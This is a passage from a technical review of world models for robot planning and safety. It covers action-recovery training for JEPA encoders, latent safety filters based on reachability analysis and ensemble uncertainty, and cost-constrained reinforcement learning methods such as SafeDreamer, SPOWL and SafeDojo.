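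The ranking also gets worse as the search proceeds. In a run of the cross-entropy method with LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.40 for the first random plans, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30. It ended near zero for all the improved versions too. The latent distance can guide the search towards a good region, but once the remaining plans are similar, it ranks them little better than chance.

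A planner can measure progress better if the encoder is trained so that latent distance reflects how long the agent needs to reach the goal. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may look close together in an image but be many steps apart. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) did this for two simple navigation tasks. Their best version allowed the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A. Compared with a standard JEPA, it raised success from 55% to 71% in a walled room with small steps, from 89% to 96% with larger steps, and from 54% to 63% in new mazes. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made the results worse, so a latent space that suits prediction may not be the best one for measuring progress.

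### Training latent states to reveal the action

Most of the proposed repairs use inverse dynamics, the extra task that Shi and colleagues added to LeWorldModel, which is to recover an action from the latent states before and after it. This task should also make a model less likely to ignore the action.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, tested whether models plan better when actions can be recovered more accurately from their latent states. They froze a collection of trained models, then trained new networks to recover the actions from each one. On the Cube task, recovery accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for the usual prediction loss. A score combining this accuracy with a second measure correctly identified the better of two models 83% of the time, and 99% of the time when their success rates differed by more than five points.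 The check takes seconds, while planning tests in a simulator take minutes or hours. However, the researchers fitted one weight in the score to the same pool of models, so the score may be less accurate for new ones.

The action must be recoverable from real transitions, meaning the encoder's outputs for two actual observations. Because a predictor receives the action as an input, its output can contain a trace of the action that no real transition contains. Chen and colleagues detect this by training one network to recover actions from real transitions and another to recover them from predicted transitions, then testing each on both kinds. When they trained a Cube model to make actions recoverable from its predictions, the recovery error fell from 37 to 11 on predicted transitions but only from 36.7 to 33.8 on real ones. Planning success rose from 74% to 78%. Applying the same training to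 real transitions cut the error on them to 15.9 and raised success to 84%. On the two easier tasks, the choice between real and predicted transitions made little difference.

Wang and colleagues add a second network that predicts the demonstrator's next action from the current latent state and the latent state of a goal shortly ahead. After one pass through the Push-T data, LeWorldModel succeeded 49% of the time on its own, 64% with action recovery alone and 93% with both additions, a combination they call DA-LeWM. But the two improved versions ranked random plans about equally well, so better ranking can't explain the jump from 64% to 93%. Each result comes from a single training run. Because the second network learns what the demonstrator would do, it might strengthen a bias towards the old goal. The study didn't test new kinds of goal.

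*Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the action only from the difference between two latent states. In Push-T, much of what the expert will do can be predicted from the block's position, so a network that receives both latent states in full can partly guess the action without learning its effect. Subtracting one state from the other removes whatever they share. With everything else equal, using the difference raised success on Push-T from 76.5% to 89.1%, while the gain on Cube was under one percentage point.

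Zhang and colleagues also tested each model with different actions from the same 512 starting situations in the two-room maze. Delta-JEPA's predictions moved in clearly different directions for different actions, while LeWorldModel's average responses overlapped and stayed close to its prediction for no action.

SMWM goes furthest in simplifying the training. Its loss is

prediction error + λ · error in recovering the action,

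with no other protection against collapse. The second term penalises a collapsed encoder, because its latent states don't reveal the action. The price is that λ needs tuning for each task. Ivashkov and colleagues used 0.1 for the two-room maze and 30 for Push-T, and a value of 0.1 made the model for the two-joint arm collapse.

The table compares each method with LeWorldModel or a close equivalent on the original goals. AITS is the version by Chen and colleagues that uses real transitions, and the DA-LeWM figures were measured after ten passes through the data.

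| Method | Two rooms | Two-joint arm | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITS | 87% → 92% | not tested | 96% → 100% | 74% → 84% |
| DA-LeWM | 87% → 96% | 86% → 87% | 96% → 99% | 74% → 81% |
| Delta-JEPA | 75% → 100% | 80% → 81% | 85% → 89% | 64% → 79% |
| SMWM | about equal | about equal | about equal | 59% → 84% |

On Cube, all four methods score between 79% and 84%, and the gains are largest in the studies with the weakest baselines. The improvement therefore seems real, but the sizes of the gains don't show which method is best.

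### What the agent doesn't control

AnyGoal gives the only test here of whether action recovery helps with new kinds of goal. SMWM was the only image-based model to hold its success rate on all four contact-free variants, including 85% on Avoid-T. Its input is one frame, compared with three for LeWorldModel, which may also have helped, because a model given recent motion can use it to predict where the expert is heading and rely less on the action. On tasks with contact, SMWM handled new goals no better than the others. Its success rate fell from 85% to 32% on Stack-T, where LeWorldModel scored 46%, and from 70% to 24% on Extract-Peg.

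The training may be partly responsible. Stack-T requires rotating the block to a particular angle, but recovering the disc's movement takes little information about that angle. In Push-T, a linear readout of the angle had an R² of 0.66 for SMWM, compared with 0.93 for the version trained with LeWorldModel's regulariser. Delta-JEPA's latent states also gave a less accurate linear readout of the block's position than LeWorldModel's.

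In simpler tests, Ivashkov and colleagues found that the encoder left out a second dot that moved at random. When a triangle turned at random and the agent could only slide it, images reconstructed from the latent state showed a blurred blob in the right place. The researchers consider this selectivity an advantage because it removes distractions. It could be dangerous in a car, because steering doesn't control where a pedestrian walks, so this training does little to make the encoder record the pedestrian's movement. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses action recovery to divide the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than the standard version.

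## Robots that check an action in imagination before taking it

A safety filter uses a world model only to veto unsafe actions, whereas a planner that searches for the best plan relies on its model for every decision. Something else, such as an imitation-trained policy or a person with a remote control, chooses the actions, and the filter uses the model to predict the state each action would lead to. If the robot could no longer avoid failure from that state, the filter substitutes a safer action.

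Engineers have long built safety filters to prevent collisions, because they can write equations for how a vehicle moves and measure its distance from an obstacle. They have no such equations for a soft, open bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the equations with a learned world model and used it to stop a robot arm from spilling a bag of Skittles.

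### Finding the point of no return

Their latent safety filter works like this:

1. A world model trains on recordings of the robot, including failures.
2. People label the images that show a failure. From these labels, a small network learns to give each latent state a safety score, ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.
3. Rollouts in the world model show, for each latent state, whether the robot can still avoid failure.
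4. During operation, the world model predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If that state is safe enough, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes one from a separate safety policy.

Step 3 uses an equation from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states that inevitably lead to failure:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the world model's prediction of the next latent state after action a, and the maximum selects the safest action. V(z) is the lowest safety score the robot will have, now or later, if it acts as safely as it can from z onwards. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. The safety policy always takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest V.

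A chain of four states shows how this works. In each state, the robot can either ease off or pull the bag upwards.

| State | ℓ | Easing off leads to | Pulling leads to | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bag on the table | 0.8 | A | B | 0.8 |
| B: bag tilted | 0.6 | A | C | 0.6 |
| C: sweets sliding out | 0.3 | D | D | −0.5 |
| D: sweets on the table | −0.5 | D | D | −0.5 |

In state C nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is positive. But both actions lead to D, so V(C) = min{0.3, −0.5} = −0.5. In state B the robot can still go back to A, so V(B) = min{0.6, 0.8} = 0.6. The filter therefore lets the robot pull in state A but not in state B.

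The maximum over actions requires an action-conditioned predictor, since a descriptive one can't tell the actions apart.

A real latent state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there are too many possible states to list in a table. Nakamura and colleagues instead approximate V and the safety policy with reinforcement learning inside the world model's rollouts. They also weight later states slightly less, which ensures the equation has a single solution.

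### Blocks and sweets

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. From 250 starting positions where a perfect controller could avoid a crash, the safety policy succeeded in 240 cases using images and the car's heading. A version that received the car's true state succeeded in 246.

They then trained another model on data in which the car never turned right. Its filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, though gaps can also make a filter too permissive.

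In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The comparison method, SQRL, used the same world model and failure classifier, but it rejected actions whose estimated risk of future failure was above a chosen limit.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
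| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row comes from 50 runs, so the drop from 36% to 20% is a little under two standard errors. The filters' failure rates are too close to rank. The clearest difference between them is that the stricter version of SQRL usually prevented the arm from finishing, while the latent safety filter never did.

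In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

The Skittles test used a real arm and a world model trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. The researchers deliberately trained a flawed policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

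The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and so moved differently. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, trained on a large collection of other images, represented the new bags as similar to the original, while the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that latent filters are useful in practice but lack strict guarantees, and that their abrupt interventions can disrupt the task. The original filter also needs retraining whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by letting the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, its filter treats any recorded image as a possible failure and learns to keep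 the latent state sufficiently different from it.

### When the model predicts an escape

A filter can be unsafe, not just overly cautious, when its world model predicts situations that its training data doesn't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car and a forbidden area that no car enters in the training data. When a rollout takes the car into that area, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place in the next step.

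The maximum in the equation for V, like a planner's search, favours actions whose predicted results are better than their real results. Suppose the robot in the Skittles example could also jerk the bag sideways in state C, which it never does in the recordings. Suppose also that the model wrongly predicts that this would lead back to state A. Then V(C) = min{0.3, 0.8} = 0.3. The filter now allows pulling in state B, and once the sweets start to slide, the safety policy jerks the bag.

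Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, looks for such errors with an ensemble, a group of five or ten small networks that separately learn to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. Each network outputs a bell curve, and the disagreement is

u = spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the individual predictions,

where entropy measures the spread. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, u is large. The new safety score is

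min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The score is negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε, so the filter treats an unreliable prediction as a failure. In the example, the sideways jerk no longer offers an escape, and V(C) is −0.5 again.

The researchers set ε using recordings kept out of training. In the two simulated tasks, the disagreement has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε on at least 95% of the steps in a new recording of the same kind. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the disagreement will exceed ε in unfamiliar ones.

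The method was tested on a simulated car, with training data mostly from an expert who avoided danger. The share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe fell from 30% to 5%. The car stayed safe 82% of the time from 181 difficult starting positions, up from 63%. The rate over all starting positions barely changed, at 97% compared with 98%, because most of them were easy.

### Separating the two gains

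Another experiment by Seo and colleagues helps show how much safety comes from predicting failures and how much from recognising unreliable predictions. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter checked the same policy from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
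|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with randomness counted as disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding known failures lowered the failure rate by 11 percentage points, and avoiding unfamiliar situations lowered it by 13. Together they lowered it by 21, so they seem to have prevented mostly different failures. This comparison is only approximate because the filter in the third row used a world model trained only on successful recordings.

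Even that filter depends on predicting what actions do. It uses the predictions to detect actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations and replaces them with actions that lead back to familiar ones. Without an action-conditioned predictor, a measure of disagreement could flag an unfamiliar situation but could not identify the actions that would get the robot out of it.

The combined filter also intervened much more often, replacing 38% of actions. Safe success rose by only four points over the filter for known failures, because many runs that would have failed now went unfinished. Counting ordinary randomness as disagreement prevented slightly more failures, but it left so many runs unfinished that the arm succeeded less often than with no filter.

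On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter. They also describe a version that stops the robot and calls for a person when the prediction for the safety policy's own action is unreliable. Stopping is usually safe for an arm but may not be for a car in traffic.

### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

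Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changes because they all learned the normal speed, and the car hits an obstacle when using UNISafe.

Their filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next observation. It then allows for a similar error in the coming prediction by using the lowest V within a distance q of the predicted state, rather than V at that state. In the Skittles example, if the model predicts state B but q is large enough to include C, the value drops from 0.6 to −0.5 and the filter intervenes.

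The radius q is a percentile of the errors so far. In the arm experiments, it starts at the 80th percentile. Each error larger than q raises the percentile by four points, and each smaller error lowers it by one, so the percentile holds steady if one error in five exceeds q. A fixed upper limit on q stops the filter from considering latent states that don't correspond to anything real.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds q, but it is loose. For a 100-step run with the settings used for their simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds q on at most 47% of steps. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

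The experiments are more encouraging. In simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The adaptive filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the time between steps, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The adaptive filter completed the task more often.

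A test on a real robot arm, which used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replayed successful and failed throws 480 times in all. With images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other filters. UNISafe also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, because that action was unlike the training data and the networks' predictions about it differed.

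Like the methods that update a world model during use, this filter reacts only after a prediction has been wrong. The car in the slippery zone had time to turn because the first prediction errors occurred some distance from the obstacle.

A filter can also permit a dangerous action when its model predicts the odds accurately. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 0.6 four times out of five, and to one with V = −0.5 otherwise. Nakamura and colleagues' equation averages V over unpredictable outcomes, which gives 0.38 here, so the filter allows the action. UNISafe does not flag the action either, because its measure of disagreement is designed to exclude randomness.

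*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the worst plausible outcome instead. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the same movement may or may not flip the egg, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The method searches for the worst result among predictions close to the model's own. It excludes latent states unlike any in the data, because otherwise almost any action could appear to end in disaster. In tests on a real arm, it reduced the filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. Using the same approach to choose among actions proposed by a policy raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

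### Refusing safe actions

The encoder limits all these filters. If it gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter can't distinguish them and can prevent the accident only by refusing the safe action too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how often this happens in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded actions into cells, grouping similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

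| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 |

In this example the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every dangerous action must refuse every action in cells 2 and 3. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the lowest refusal rate such a filter can achieve on the recorded data. The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a real filter can make finer distinctions, so it is best used for comparing encoders.

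One experiment compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal and a block was placed at random. When a filter refused a push, the ball braked. Each filter's threshold was set to allow about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | not applicable | 0% | 72% | 48% |
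| The world model's | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| The world model's, also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The other two led to even fewer collisions, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether. The goal percentages cover only the 109 runs in which the block did not cut off the goal. The study used one maze and one world model.

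The world model's encoder had discarded information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter using this encoder treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The world model had trained partly by recovering actions, which does little to make an encoder record a block that the agent doesn't control. It also received the ball's position and speed directly, so it probably needed little from the images.

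The 2% limit hid this problem because it applied to all dangerous actions together, and most of them involved walls. The same filter allowed 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 3% for the separate encoder. The limit also depends on new actions resembling the random ones used to set the threshold, and a planner's actions may not resemble them.

### Signs of a false prediction

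Disagreement within an ensemble is only one sign that a prediction may be wrong. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of error in models that generate images. The encoder and decoder may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The predictor's output may not depend on the action. A rollout may also include an impossible event, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

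They test three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- turning the predicted latent state into an image, encoding that image, and measuring how far the result is from the original prediction;
- measuring how much the prediction changes during the last steps of generating it;
- generating the prediction several times from different random noise and measuring how much the results vary.

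More movement in a scene raises all three signals, so the researchers divide each by the typical amount of movement. On 9,000 clips kept out of training, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the rollout's error. But the clips came from tasks in the training data, and none of the signals compares a prediction with what happened next. They might therefore miss errors in places like the slippery zone, where the model is consistently wrong.

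*MEND* uses a network trained on real transitions to measure how far a predicted latent state is from any state that could follow the current one. Its AUROC was up to 0.80 in one simulated maze and 0.69 in a second. Checking whether the predicted change matched the action gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, because even false predictions contained traces of the action.

MEND's detector ignores the action, which is a serious gap for a safety filter. If a car brakes too late, stopping in time and crashing may both be possible states, but only the crash follows from that action. The detector can therefore more easily flag a car that passes through a wall than one that stops sooner than it should. The same network can adjust a suspect prediction towards a more plausible state, but this reduced the error by only 3% to 6%, and nobody has tested whether it improves an agent's decisions.

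Collecting data where the model is unreliable addresses the cause more directly. Hansen and Wang used their first warning signal to choose actions whose predictions looked false, then took those actions in the simulator and trained on the results. They collected 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks and measured planning on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Additional training data | Planning score |
|---|---|
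| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with suspect predictions | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Targeted data closed over half of the gap between no new data and expert data. Random data made the model's predictions much more accurate but did not improve its plans. The study used only three planning runs per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. It also did not measure safety.

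This kind of data collection sends an agent towards the situations that UNISafe avoids. That is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to actually fail sometimes. The Skittles filter needed 150 recorded spills, which were inexpensive, but nobody could crash 150 cars on public roads to train a driving model.

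## Planning under a limit on harm

Instead of adding a safety filter, researchers can put a limit on harm into the planner's own objective. They set a budget, b, for the total safety cost of a run, and the agent looks for the highest reward it can earn within that budget:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · rewardₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · costₜ ] ≤ b

E is the average over runs, and γ again makes later steps count for less. In most of the tests below, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle or enters a hazardous area.

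The usual way to solve this problem is to put a price, λ, on cost and maximise

reward − λ · (cost − b).

The penalty per unit of harm is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while average harm is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while average harm is below the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot must keep its average harm at or below 2. Its slow route earns a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of harm, and its fast route earns 16 and causes 4. With a penalty of 1 per unit of harm, the routes are worth 9 and 12, so the robot takes the fast one and exceeds the limit, which raises the penalty. With a penalty of 3, they are worth 7 and 4, so the robot takes the slow one. With a penalty of 2, they are worth the same, and the best policy takes the fast route one time in three, for an average harm of exactly 2 and an average reward of 12. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that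 nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

### SafeDreamer

An agent without a world model learns how much harm an action does by taking it. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) has the agent estimate this harm, called cost, in rollouts simulated by a world model. It builds on DreamerV3, which learns a world model by reconstructing its observations and trains a policy on the model's rollouts. *SafeDreamer* adds one network that predicts the cost at each latent state and another, the cost critic, that estimates how much cost will follow after the rollout ends.

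One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action with the cross-entropy method, using 500 action sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds. The planner scales each sequence's predicted harm up to the length of a whole episode and compares the result with the limit. If enough sequences stay within the limit, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted harm.

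In an episode of 1,000 steps with a budget of 2, a 15-step plan passes this test only if its predicted cost is below 0.03, so a single clearly predicted collision rules it out. The budget is above zero because the cost network outputs a small positive number even in safe states, and a zero budget could reject every plan.

A second version ranks the passing plans by reward minus λ times the long-run cost, using the cost critic to estimate costs beyond the 15 steps. It sets λ from the costs of real episodes. A third version uses λ to train a policy on imagined rollouts, and it makes decisions faster because it does no planning while it acts.

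The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazards. On five tasks with camera images, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a limit on harm, while causing 94.3% less measured harm. On two tasks with sensor readings, methods without a world model could reduce harm but earned much less reward.

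In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average safety cost of 2.2. PPO, with penalties for crashes built into its reward, arrived 72% of the time, with an average cost of 14.1. The two methods differ in both the model and how they handle cost, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The cars also trained and drove on the same road.

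Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 isolates the effect of the limit better, since the two have similar world models. The comparison shows that a world model doesn't make an agent careful unless the agent's objective counts harm. In a racing game that counts skidding as harm, DreamerV3 earned 775 points with a harm score of 580, while SafeDreamer earned 763 with a harm score of 0.04. In a harder racing simulation, the limit cut the harm score from 56 to 0.4 and the reward from 32 to 25.

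Even a planner with perfect predictions can be unsafe if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Huang and colleagues let a planner use the simulator itself as its model, with a 15-step horizon and no cost critic. The planner struggled to avoid moving obstacles, and they attribute this to the missing critic.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An agent that discovers hazards by running into them may do a lot of damage before it becomes safe. Researchers therefore report both the finished policy's harm per episode and the average harm per step over all of training.

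*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports both for its own method, SPOWL, and several others. SPOWL adds predictions of harm to TD-MPC2. It judges plans against its current policy rather than a fixed limit on harm for each plan. It simulates that policy in the world model, then looks for plans with at least as much predicted reward and no more predicted harm. If the value estimates do not favour the planned action on both reward and harm, the agent takes the policy's action instead.

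A fixed limit on each short plan can be looser than it seems because the agent keeps replanning. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that a limit of 1 on each three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

These are averages of their results on the five tasks with the two simplest robots, after 5 million steps of training:

| Method | World model | Reward | Finished policy's cost per episode | Cost per 10,000 training steps |
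|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, no limit | Yes | 28.8 | 84.0 | 858 |
| SPOWL | Yes | 20.1 | 2.9 | 180 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 7.3 | 3.6 | 148 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | No | 3.1 | 26.8 | 270 |
| CPO, budget 25 | No | 9.5 | 26.2 | 308 |
| CVPO, budget 25 | No | 11.6 | 31.9 | 316 |

The finished SPOWL policy incurs about a ninth of the cost of PPO-Lagrangian's, but SPOWL's cost during training is only a third lower. At 180 units per 10,000 steps, the training cost reaches about 90,000 units over 5 million steps, which would be unacceptable for a physical robot. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and say they aim to reduce them next.

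SafeDreamer caused the least harm during training, partly because it did little, and its reward on the button-pressing task was 0.1. Among the methods without a world model, PPO-Lagrangian is the fairest comparison because CPO and CVPO had a looser limit on harm. However, methods without a world model usually need more than 5 million steps.

The two studies found different effects from reconstruction. Measured harm stopped falling when Huang and colleagues removed it from SafeDreamer's world model, but Latyshev and colleagues found that adding it to SPOWL reduced reward without improving safety. This may be because SPOWL receives distance readings that already show where the obstacles are, while SafeDreamer's encoder has to find them in images. Reconstruction may keep the encoder from leaving obstacles out of its representation.

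### Moving the collisions into imagination

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a limit on harm to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. The policy is trained entirely inside a video world model, where 16 attempts are simulated from each situation. One network scores each attempt's progress, and another predicts the chance of touching an obstacle. Training favours the attempts that do better than the others, with a Lagrange multiplier balancing progress against the risk of contact.

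The method needs examples of collisions, which come from simulation. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the contact predictor trained on 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included a collision. The real robots supplied only collision-free demonstrations, so training required no physical accidents.

In simulation, SafeDojo completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best earlier method, which has a limit on harm but no world model. The gain came mostly from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks, SafeDojo completed the task in 64.5% of runs and SafeVLA in 54.25%, while SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73% of runs and SafeVLA in 71%. With obstacles in new places, their rates of completing the task without a collision appear to differ by one run in 800, and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions.

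The limit itself seems to help. WMPO, which also trains in a world model but ignores safety, avoided collisions in only 64% of runs on the original layouts. On real robot arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks, SafeDojo completed the task safely in 70% of trials, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. WoVR, another world-model method without a limit, completed the task in 66% of trials but did so safely in only 22%.

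SafeDojo limits the average predicted probability of contact over the 16 riskiest steps of an imagined attempt. The finished policy scored 0.10, below the limit of 0.20. *SafeDojo* notes that this does not establish that the robot meets the original limit in the real world.

### Safe because it stands still

Some tasks take too many steps for a world model to predict in one rollout. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work between two policies. One picks a nearby subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, and the other moves the robot towards it. A cost model rates how safe each subgoal is. During training, the world model simulates the second policy for a random number of steps, and the cost model rates the safety of the place where the robot ends up.

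In a C-shaped maze with a cost limit of 25, a simulated four-legged robot reached the goal 88% of the time at an average cost of 15.2. The cost was lower with SafeDreamer (13.0) and with CUP, a method without a world model (6.8), but the robot never reached the goal with either. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these costs were low mainly because the robot stayed where it was.

The meaning of "safe" also depends on the limit. With the new method, a robot in a W-shaped maze succeeded 35% of the time and spent 183 steps per episode too close to a wall, over a third of the 500-step maximum. This counts as compliance because the limit was 200.

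The method can't avoid violations during training. It begins with 30,000 random steps, after which the cost model identifies only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. Still, choosing safe subgoals lowered the cost during and after training.

The paper's simpler navigation tests do not add independent evidence about SafeDreamer. SafeDreamer's scores on two of them are the same as in the SPOWL study, which the same three researchers wrote.

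### Plans that look safe by mistake

Planners tend to favour plans whose scores are too high, a problem called model exploitation. A limit on predicted harm doesn't prevent this, because a dangerous plan passes if the model fails to predict the harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate plans go slowly around a hazard and 900 cut quickly through it. The model correctly classifies all the slow plans as safe and 98% of the fast ones as dangerous. The other 18 fast plans pass along with the 100 slow ones. The planner picks one of those 18 because they are faster, so the robot drives into the hazard even though the model classified 98.2% of the plans correctly.

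Wang and colleagues warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a model's confidence can be well calibrated on average but still wrong for the plans a planner selects.

A common remedy is pessimism. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty, u, from the reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − κ · u

Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and a shortcut has a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 5. The planner subtracts κ times the uncertainty from each predicted reward. With κ = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 9.5 and 11.5, so the planner takes the shortcut. With κ = 2, they are 8 and 4, so it stays on the familiar route. If the shortcut is in fact worth 14, the planner then earns 4 points less on every trip, and it never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty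 about the shortcut.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a penalty for model uncertainty to a plan's predicted safety cost, so uncertain plans reach the safety limit sooner. Agents broke the limit when the penalty's weight, κ, was too small, and often learned nothing useful when it was 10. The full method therefore adjusts κ using the safety costs the agent incurs. With this method, a simulated running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes, far less often than with the methods used for comparison. In a racing game with camera images, the method reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them.

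Pessimism works only if u is high where the model is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, as they did about the car in the slippery zone, which leaves u low. Confounded records, like those in the medical example, cause the same problem, because more of them would shrink the penalty but not the error.

### When the average hides the worst run

All these budgets limit average harm. If 99 runs do no harm and one does 1,000 units, the mean is 10, well within a budget of 25. Even with the best possible policy, the delivery robot exceeds its budget on a third of its trips.

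The C-shaped maze is a less artificial case. Gorbov and colleagues trained their method five times, report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3, and conclude that it consistently met the limit of 25. But if 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five trained agents, at least one must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can have a standard deviation of at most about 13.

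A stricter rule could cap the average harm in the worst 1% of runs, which is 1,000 in the first example. Another option is to include the remaining budget in the agent's state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Huang and colleagues tested two methods of this second kind and report that existing methods still fail to reach zero violations. For any rule about rare, harmful runs, estimating how often they happen also requires enough of them in the data.

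### The missing experiment

Results so far show that combining a cost limit with a world model can reduce violations, but not how much of the reduction depends on treating actions as interventions.

Wang and colleagues propose a grading scheme that helps explain why. They grade the directness of each result:

- E1 evidence tests the learned predictor or its specific contribution.
- E2 evidence tests a neighbouring part, such as a controller.
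- E3 evidence tests a whole system without isolating the world model's role.
- E4 evidence is background.

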